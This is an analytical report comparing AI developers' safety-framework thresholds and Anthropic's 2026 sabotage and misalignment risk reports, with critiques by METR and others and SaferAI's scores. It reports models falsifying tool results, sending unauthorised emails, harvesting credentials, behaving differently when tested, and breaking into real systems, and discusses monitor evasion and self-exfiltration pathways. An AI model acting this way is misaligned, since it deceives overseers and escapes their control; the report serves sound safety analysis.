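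The model fits the Cyber 3 scenario in Meta's framework almost exactly. Meta describes fraud on a much larger scale than today's, including "pig butchering", in which a criminal builds up a victim's trust before stealing their savings. It lists managing accounts and money automatically as abilities to watch for. A loss of $2 billion would very likely count as a "significant financial loss". Meta would probably rate the model as high risk, and could not deploy it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

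Google DeepMind's cyber level fits poorly because the model attacks people, not computers. Its manipulation level fits better because the victims talk to the model, and it changes what they believe and do. The company would have to decide whether personal savings are one of its "identified high stakes contexts" and whether $2 billion is severe. The model might cross the threshold, but an outsider couldn't say so with confidence.

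The model would not cross any of OpenAI's thresholds. The upper cyber tiers involve attacks on computer systems or the use of software flaws. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which it describes mainly in terms of public opinion and democratic processes. The total loss of $2 billion is above the $1 billion in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that definition refers to a single incident, and the loss comes from 100,000 separate thefts. The total is also far below the hundreds of billions that the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI could still act against the criminals through its usage rules and monitoring.

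The model doesn't match any of Anthropic's four threat entries. xAI could assess it as manipulation, but hasn't published a threshold for that.

If criminals used the same model to influence an election instead, Meta would have no scenario for it. OpenAI would have a category that described the harm but no tier to place the model in. Google DeepMind's threshold might still apply if the voters talked to the model. Someone who compared the companies only by their manipulation categories would conclude that Meta did the least and miss that it has the most specific public scenario about persuading people to give away their money.

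### Loss of control

OpenAI, xAI and Meta all define loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta's definition also requires that people "cannot feasibly regain" that ability and that the system could have significant effects in the real world. OpenAI's definition would therefore cover a model that evaded its developer's controls for two days before staff stopped it, but Meta's would not.

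Meta looks for the failure of two controls instead of waiting for such an event. These are its ability to evaluate a model before release and its ability to monitor the model in use. In Meta's scenarios, evaluation fails because AI development outpaces the company's tests or because models behave differently when tested. Monitoring fails because a model disables its monitors or behaves well only where it is monitored. Meta reasons that many disasters could happen only if one of these controls failed, so it can test for those failures without predicting the disaster itself.

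OpenAI's three tiers combine two abilities, how well a model works and how well it hides:

- In Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow tests that push it to do so.
- In Tier 2, it roughly matches a human expert on long projects and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods".
- In Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

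Tier 2 includes evading people who read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The tiers are defined as if skill and stealth grow together. A model that was excellent at hiding but mediocre at long projects wouldn't clearly fit any tier, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its table which ability should determine the tier.

Google DeepMind sets a lower threshold than OpenAI. Its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness applies when a model understands its surroundings and can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that the company "cannot rule out" serious damage to human control. A model that could fool simple monitoring but not a thorough investigation would reach this level but not OpenAI's Tier 2, which requires reliable evasion of several methods.

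The phrase "cannot rule out" also affects the burden of proof. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a model counts as crossing the threshold if tests are inconclusive. OpenAI's Tier 2 refers to a model that "demonstrates" the ability, which seems to require positive evidence. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Meta's more demanding tests for evasion contain a similar clause, so the three companies hold nearly the same position on this point despite their different wording.

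Anthropic focuses on sabotage and pays more attention to how people use a model. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce. It considers sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. In that case, the likelihood depends on the models' goals and on the monitoring. Under Anthropic's account, two companies with the same model could therefore face different risks if one of them let the model work unsupervised, even though the model would be in the same OpenAI tier at both.

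The February 2026 edition of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework lists separate thresholds for "advanced autonomy" and "loss of control", while OpenAI combines the two in a single set of tiers.

#### How firm the definitions are

Most of these definitions are provisional. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. Meta says its loss-of-control threat modelling "remains nascent". It says it is still studying how to handle models that copy themselves out of the company's control, and how to respond if people gradually lose the ability to check a model's decisions. xAI describes exact scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It tests models in simulated environments, measures tendencies such as deception, and monitors models after release.

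xAI once published a number. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, called this threshold "crazy", and added that xAI released a model called Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the model was meant for writing code and was less capable than Grok 4, so the result was not a serious concern.

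xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds" in the edition it issued on 31 December. The June 2026 edition has none in its passages on the four harms. The old threshold was weak, but outsiders could notice when a model failed it, and the new text gives them no such opportunity.

Meta now uses the same test, MASK. Its illustrative threshold for a model that has already shown certain dangerous abilities is a score of at least 40 per cent. Because this is a minimum, it suggests that the score is the share of answers that are not dishonest. If so, a model could be dishonest up to 60 per cent of the time and still pass. That is more lenient than xAI's old limit, although Grok Code Fast 1 would have failed both. Meta also considers other evidence, including a limit of 50 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, so meeting the MASK threshold would not be enough on its own.

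### Automated AI research

A model that could do AI research might help build a better model, which could then do even more of the research. Google DeepMind defines two levels of this capability. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once the company has used it to make AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who are improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

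The acceleration level is unusual because a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind can use evidence from its own research to judge whether a model is near that level, and argues that this is reliable because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For misuse risks, it assumes the opposite, that attackers may try harder than its testers.

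The automation level includes a cost condition, so a model that could replace a research team at ten times the cost would not reach it. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the second reading would set a much higher threshold.

Meta treats automated research as one way to lose control, because new abilities could appear faster than the company can test for them. It looks for a model that can do a senior Meta engineer's research on improving AI, or one that produces AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind's acceleration level uses the same phrase, but Meta explains how it would measure the acceleration. Within 18 months, models would have to reach the top of at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and do so within six months of each benchmark's release.

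An outsider could check Meta's measure using public data, but it could detect a change late. If two benchmarks came out six months apart and models took six months to master each, Meta could confirm the change only a year after the first benchmark appeared. The measure might also give a false alarm if the benchmarks happened to be easy. Google DeepMind's unexplained "substantially" avoids both problems but leaves the decision to the company.

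OpenAI's compliance framework has no separate tier for AI research. It places self-improvement under loss of control, where OpenAI defines the tiers by comparing a model with human experts, without reference to the pace of progress. OpenAI's separate thresholds for self-improvement are in its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's definition is broader than the others. It covers models that speed up progress in "key domains", of which Anthropic considers AI research the most important. Anthropic says that people in control of these models could upset the balance of power within or between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could cause the harm themselves. A model that transformed another key field but did nothing for AI research could fall under Anthropic's threat model, but it would not reach either of Google DeepMind's research levels.

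xAI does not include automated research among its four primary risks.

Suppose a model let a company make two years of progress in one, while people still chose the projects and checked the results. Google DeepMind would probably say the model had reached the acceleration level but not the automation level. Meta would count the speedup if the benchmarks showed it. Anthropic's concern about rapid acceleration would apply. Under OpenAI's compliance framework, the doubling alone would not put the model in a higher tier.

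Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the same difficulty. Anthropic judged in February that the model was far from being able to fully automate research in key domains, but also described it as highly capable, "though not fully reliable", at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. A model reaches Meta's first checkpoint, which triggers closer testing, when it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Opus 4.6 might therefore have been close to that checkpoint while still far from the danger Anthropic described. The two findings are compatible because the checkpoint leads only to further tests, but a headline that a model had "reached a loss-of-control checkpoint" would sound much more alarming than Anthropic's account.

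### What crossing a threshold commits a company to

A strict threshold means little if the company can easily proceed after a model crosses it. In Meta's first framework, the action for a critical-risk model was "Stop", and for a high-risk model it was "Do not release". In version 2, Meta changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the threshold for high risk. A model now has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, whereas before it had to be essential to one, so more models will reach the high level.

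The other companies' rules are similar. Under its compliance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Google DeepMind and xAI also proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The tiers and levels vary, but each company promises to add safeguards until it is satisfied. Meta's rule is somewhat firmer because its safeguards must reduce the risk to a level Meta has defined, at which the model could not contribute substantially to any of its scenarios.

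When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable for release, it can also consider what other companies' models already do. It reasons that if a rival has released a similar model with few safeguards, Google DeepMind's own release probably adds little risk. This partly undoes the strict baseline it uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which measures uplift against a world without generative AI. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

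OpenAI and xAI are the clearest case of companies using the same words to make different commitments. Their frameworks use an identical sentence to say that, before accepting a risk, they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI publishes its tiers for three of its four risks, but xAI publishes none in its discussion of the four harms, so a reader can't tell what xAI reviews.

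### The harms compared

The table shows the most specific treatment of each harm in the documents compared above. "Concrete scenario" means that the company says, even in outline, who or what causes the harm, how, and with what result. "Threshold only" means that the company states a level of ability but gives no such scenario. "Mention only" means that the company names or discusses the harm but does neither.

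The Anthropic entries cover only its February 2026 risk report, not its compliance frameworks, and "absent" in those entries means that the harm is not one of the report's four threats. A company may also have scenarios it hasn't published. Google DeepMind and xAI say they have developed scenarios for their main risks, and Google DeepMind's CBRN level refers to "reference scenarios" that are not given alongside it.

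| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Mention only | Threshold only | Threshold only | Concrete scenario | Mention only |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Concrete scenario | Threshold only | Threshold only | Concrete scenario | Mention only |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Mention only | Threshold only, shared with other CBRN threats | Mention only | Mention only |
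| Manipulation | Absent | Mention only | Threshold only, exploratory | Absent, though scams appear under cyberattack | Mention only |
| Loss of control | Concrete scenario, as sabotage | Threshold only, mostly exploratory | Threshold only | Concrete scenario | Mention only |
| Automated AI research | Concrete scenario, in outline | Threshold only, in the Preparedness Framework | Threshold only | Concrete scenario, under loss of control | Absent |

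## How developers get from a scenario to a risk rating

A threshold describes what a model can do. To rate the model's risk, a company also has to judge how likely that ability is to cause harm and how often its safeguards would prevent it. Anthropic explains these judgements in its February 2026 risk report, which is just over 100 pages long, and in its second, published on 14 August, which is 186. METR reviewed two parts of the February reasoning, so outsiders can see where an informed critic found it weak.

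### What the labels measure

OpenAI's labels and Anthropic's ratings measure different things. OpenAI's Critical label for GPT-6 Astra describes what the model can do, not the danger that remains once safeguards are working. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was already slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

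Anthropic rates the danger that remains after safeguards. Suppose a model can break into almost any network, but its developer lets only ten vetted security firms use it and reads every session. The model could be Critical on OpenAI's scale while the remaining risk was low on Anthropic's. The labels alone therefore can't show whether Astra is more dangerous than Claude models, even though they make it look far more dangerous.

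OpenAI judges the risk that remains after safeguards separately, when it decides whether to deploy a model. In 2023 it promised scores for risk before and after safeguards, which would have shown readers how much it expected the safeguards to reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels also leave out the effect of safeguards. If the company announces that a Gemini model has or hasn't reached one, readers still need its separate judgement about safeguards to know how much risk remains.

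### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic first tried this kind of argument as a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models of summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. Anthropic (2025) published the report on 28 October, relying largely on evidence up to 20 August, more than two months earlier.

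Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models fell short of its threshold for automated AI research. In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explained that showing this required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and included nearly the same argument in its risk report later that month.

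Anthropic makes four claims:

- its usual training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals;
- its tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6;
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests;
- Opus 4.6 is too limited at hidden reasoning and at long, complex plans to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are working.

The claims depend on each other, because clean test results are only weak evidence of safety unless Anthropic is right that the model can't hide dangerous goals. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance before any testing that the model has such goals. If the tests would miss such a model one time in five, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would miss it four times in five, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 4 per cent.

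#### The evidence for the claims

Anthropic supports its claim about training by pointing out that people had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of dangerous goals. It considers Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 for this record to be reassuring. It warns that the argument won't apply to all future models, because it works only when a new model resembles a predecessor and is not much more capable.

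Anthropic also argues that its training doesn't reward a model for seeking power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. A task that took months or affected the real world might teach it that gaining influence leads to reward. Anthropic wrote on 11 February that it avoids such tasks, and stated more firmly in the later risk report that it does not use them. It also had another Claude model, Opus 4.5, score every training environment for these incentives from 0 to 100, so its argument depends partly on that model's judgement. No score was above 18, although the check failed to run on a small minority of environments.

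Anthropic's researchers have also trained misaligned models on purpose. These models tended to be clumsy. Some misbehaved in one setting but not in another, and those trained to lie usually admitted it when pressed. Anthropic treats this as some evidence that a small accident in training would not create a model with a subtle and consistent hidden goal.

The tests of Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internal workings, and monitoring of early use. They showed that the model sometimes sent emails without permission, aggressively collected login credentials, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. In some tests where it operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks this behaviour comes largely from eagerness to finish assigned tasks, and says it doesn't suggest a dangerous goal that the model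 would work to conceal.

Anthropic is less confident about "context-dependent" misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in rare situations. No set of tests can cover every situation, so the company assumes it has missed some rare forms. It also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to, which it called concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

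#### The safeguards and the eight pathways

Anthropic then considers what would stop a model that did try to cause harm. Its safeguards include automated review of how staff use Claude Code, checks on proposed changes to the company's software, security monitoring, and people noticing problems as they work with the model. Anthropic considers these safeguards and the limits on what Opus 4.6 can do when it assesses eight pathways from sabotage to a later catastrophe.

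METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged each pathway separately. The table gives its view of Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 adds little risk through each pathway, and of Anthropic's reasoning.

| Pathway | METR on the conclusion | METR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliberately poor work across much safety research | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| 2. Sabotage of particular safety research | Agrees | Sufficient |
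| 3. Hidden weaknesses in code that a future misaligned model could use | Agrees | Sufficient |
| 4. Poisoned training data for future models | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| 5. Copying itself out of the company's control and operating alone | Agrees | Sufficient |
| 6. Running unauthorised copies inside the company for a long time | Agrees | Sufficient |
| 7. Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | Agrees | Sufficient |
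| 8. Distortion of decisions in major governments | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |

Even if all eight judgements are right, the overall rating depends on the eight pathways covering most of the danger. METR accepted that low risk on all eight would indicate low risk overall. The commentator thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic used the same eight pathways again in August, and he argues that a company that has planned its defences around a known list learns little about how they would work against something unexpected. He thinks the list would be better evidence if Anthropic had designed its defences without considering those pathways. His objection is strong because the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown that models can cause trouble in ways their developer didn't plan for.

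### What "very low but not negligible" means

Anthropic's summary of its four February ratings gives no probability for any of them. The ratings range from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. The only percentage near the sabotage rating is the threshold for treating a version of the threat as a priority, which is a 50 per cent increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. That figure measures the size of the problem, not the likelihood of sabotage.

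A careful person could describe a yearly chance of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 as "very low", but the expected harm from the same catastrophe would differ by a factor of 100. Such phrases are more useful for comparing one Anthropic document with the next. The table does this for sabotage, which Anthropic had renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. The April entry comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

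| Published | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The risk rose in both April and August, but the main word in the rating changed only in August. Readers can tell that the risk increased, but not by how much. If "very low" covers everything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could have grown a hundredfold between October and April and still been rated "very low".

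#### What the reader cannot check

The public version of the sabotage report leaves out some of the evidence. Anthropic removed passages that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Its technical staff could read these passages, and it offered them to some outside reviewers and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

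METR read all five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels and thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that publishing the passages would do the company some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, and it said the hidden text had little influence on its conclusions. This is reassuring about those five passages, but not about the appendix that Anthropic withheld entirely from the wider risk report.

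Private correspondence seems to have mattered more. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. For example, METR learned that the check on training environments had failed for 4 per cent of them, and that people had then reviewed those cases. The public report did not include this reassurance. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published each of these answers.

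In one answer to METR, Anthropic said that its tests of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

### METR's objections on sabotage

METR agreed with the overall rating, in Anthropic's own words, but said it relied partly on other evidence. It was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided whether to release the model.

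METR agreed with two of the four claims, that the tests had found no dangerous goals and that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to plan and reason in secret. It mostly agreed with the claim about training. It was uncertain whether the model was incapable of hiding its goals. The strength of the test evidence depends on this last claim, because a model that can hide its goals could have dangerous ones that the tests miss.

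METR's main concern was evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested roughly as often as Opus 4.5's did, and that this awareness had a moderate effect on its behaviour. Anthropic thought better tests and monitoring of real use compensated for this. METR wanted a much deeper analysis, because so much of the evidence came from artificial scenarios and from honeypots, which are tests that offer a model an apparent chance to misbehave. METR also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

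In April, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, examined the same question for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment in that model, and had concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood disputed how reliable the assessment was, so the argument for this more capable model had the same weak point as the earlier one.

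METR's other major objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees, which METR thought might miss a dangerous new ability. METR found few predictions that a later test could prove wrong, such as a list of long tasks the model would fail. It also noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, almost any test result short of disaster is compatible with the claim that the model has no dangerous goals.

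METR was also less willing than Anthropic to rely on Opus 4.5's good record. After learning privately how the two models' training differed and running its own tests, METR thought the changes were too large for that record to be strongly reassuring. It added that dangerous goals might also come from the earlier stages of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text or from examples, not only from the reinforcement learning Anthropic concentrated on.

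The rating also depends on how other companies use Claude. METR wanted Anthropic to state that extending its conclusion to later models assumes, among other things, that no other major developer is using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. If another developer did so, the case on pathway 7 would be much weaker even if the model stayed the same.

### METR's objections on automated research

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. METR (2026) found the evidence for that rating inadequate, and reported in May that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had to rely only on the February report.

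According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had become too capable for the task-based tests. A sample this small can miss a substantial minority. If 17 per cent of all technical staff thought the model could automate their research, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

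The survey had problems that a larger sample would not have solved. METR criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to surveys like this one. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This is a small error, but in a survey of 16, each answer makes up about 6 per cent of the total.

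METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate AI research. A model that can't replace researchers might still make their work much faster, and that could also contribute to the harms Anthropic described, such as a sudden shift in the balance of power.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The rating may well have been right, but a reader with only Anthropic's report had no good reason to believe it.

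Anthropic appears to have accepted some of this. METR expected the company to revise the public report and published a second review that allowed for the planned changes, but advised readers to use the original. On 29 April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when thezvi wrote about it.

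### Why the ratings changed in August

Axios reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The tests deliberately ran the models without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access.

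The new report also has a more formal argument. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects after safeguards. It divides misalignment into what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that shows up in few. For each kind it multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

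Anthropic then makes eight claims about parts of this calculation. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to think and act in secret. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims fail if this one is false. A model that can act covertly is more likely to have an undiscovered goal and to get past the safeguards.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Anthropic is 95 per cent sure its models can't act covertly. If it is right, there is a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous hidden goal, and safeguards fail one time in ten. If it is wrong, the chance of such a goal is 10 per cent, and safeguards fail eight times in ten. The overall chance of harm that gets past the safeguards is about 0.5 per cent, and roughly four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely case in which Anthropic is wrong. Averaging each quantity across the two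 cases separately and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.2 per cent.

According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims pointed to a "very low" risk from the eight pathways but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He agreed with the choice and noted another reason for it. Anthropic's eighth claim puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

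thezvi found other claims less convincing. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would catch it at least once. He replied that Anthropic had overlooked the break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The tests were not the same as internal use, so the failure doesn't disprove the claim, but it is a reason to want evidence of how often the monitoring works.

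Anthropic also changed its definition of the threat. The February definition included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes position, but the August one, by thezvi's account, excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The August rating is higher even though it covers a narrower set of events, so comparing the two labels understates the change. thezvi thinks the exclusion is unwise because most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of what its models were trying to do.

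#### Automated research

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company said AI had significantly sped up its research, though it did not believe the pace had doubled.

Anthropic's definition of its threshold for AI research includes a doubling. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not in how much each researcher gets done. A company whose staff became twice as productive could therefore correctly report that it hadn't reached the threshold, since progress also depends on the supply of computer chips and the time that experiments take.

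Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones. Axios quotes the company as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test puts an upper limit on a model's ability if the model fails most of the tasks, but once it passes nearly all of them, the score shows only that the model is at least that good, and a much stronger model would score almost the same. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic then has to rely on softer evidence, such as staff opinions and estimates of how much time AI saves, which METR had already criticised in May.

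Commentators disagree about whether the rating changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it stayed at "low" with noticeably less conviction. But February's rating was "very low", so if August's rating is "low", this rating rose too.

The post also reports that the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose, though no higher than "low", after Anthropic found what The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. Anthropic had revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. In thezvi's reading, the threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, so the February and August assessments don't measure quite the same thing.

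#### The unreleased model

The August report also covers a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which customers can't use. Anthropic uses it heavily inside the company, along with Mythos 5, for coding and generating data. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

Including the model makes sense because several of the eight pathways involve Anthropic's own research and need no outside user. Including it also gave the public information it might not otherwise have had, since system cards accompany only released models and California keeps assessments of internal use confidential.

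Model 2 looks like a minor update on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, but it shows a clear jump on the measure most relevant to automated research. thezvi reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On the other measure, which tracks how far models can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 per cent for the older Mythos Preview. The report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication, so Anthropic may have been using different models by the time people read it.

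### Marginal and industry-wide risk

For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk from its own models and the "absolute" risk if the industry behaved as Anthropic does, and the two can be very different.

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 per cent without AI. One model raises that chance to 5 per cent. Each of the other four adds only 0.1 percentage points, because most attackers need just one model. Later generations are more dangerous, and all five developers release them at about the same time.

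| Generation of models | Yearly chance of an attack with all five | What each developer adds, given the other four | What all five add together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4% | 0.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Second | 10.4% | 0.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Third | 20.4% | 0.1 points | 19.4 points |

Every developer can truthfully report the same tiny addition to the chance of an attack in each generation, while that chance nearly quadruples. The five reports add up to half a percentage point, which by the third generation is less than 3 per cent of what AI has added. The comparison also makes a company's model look safer if it releases second. The first company to release a third-generation model causes most of the jump, but if it expects rivals to follow within weeks, it can argue that the jump would have happened anyway.

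A company does need to know how much risk it would remove by withdrawing a model, and marginal assessment estimates this. If one of the five withdrew its third-generation model, the chance of an attack would fall only from 20.4 to 20.3 per cent. The company would also lose whatever good it could do by staying in business. Anthropic makes this argument when it says its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, citing benefits such as making safety practices practical for others and informing the world about AI. If those benefits are real, they could easily outweigh a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an attack.

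But all five companies can reason this way, in which case none of them withdraws. The total risk falls only if they act together or a government makes them, so voters and regulators need the industry-wide figure. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that risk reports should state the absolute risk even where the marginal risk is small. GovAI thinks the value of Anthropic's new policy depends partly on how other companies react to it. If they copied the marginal assessment but left out the industry-wide one, each company would look safer while the public would know less about the total risk.

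Anthropic's industry-wide figure assumes that every developer behaves like Anthropic. If some rivals have weaker safeguards, the real total is higher. Anthropic couldn't easily calculate that total because it doesn't know what its competitors' models can do or how well those companies protect them.

The marginal comparison also suits some threats better than others. A criminal who can't use Claude may turn to another company's model, so it is reasonable to ask how much risk Claude adds. The comparison is less useful for sabotage inside Anthropic, where there is little existing risk to subtract. A competitor's model can't access Anthropic's training data or safety research unless Anthropic allows it, so Anthropic itself creates almost all of the risk.

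## How outside assessors score the disclosures

METR examined two parts of one company's reasoning in depth. Other groups score many companies against the same criteria, which makes comparison easier, but it is hard to tell from a single score why a company earned it. The results can also conflict. One study put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another put Meta far behind.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

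SaferAI has scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that METR counted as having one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judges each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (mainly with safeguards), and governance.

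A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and a second scored governance, then two others checked the results for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each score, more than 100,000 words in total, so a company that disagrees with its score can see what to dispute.

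| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
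| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The study's summary gives 51 per cent, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28 per cent as the best possible score for analysing risks. OpenAI was not the best on every risk-analysis criterion, so 54 per cent is more likely to be right.

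Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31 per cent on risk modelling, the part of the study closest to scenario writing. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta scored highest because it gave a threat scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent. xAI listed five steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI, which the team considered the best example in the industry. But no company published a probability or severity score for its scenarios.

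Cohere came last overall but did best at ranking harms by importance. It rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but didn't do so for particular scenarios. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't seem to apply it to particular scenarios either.

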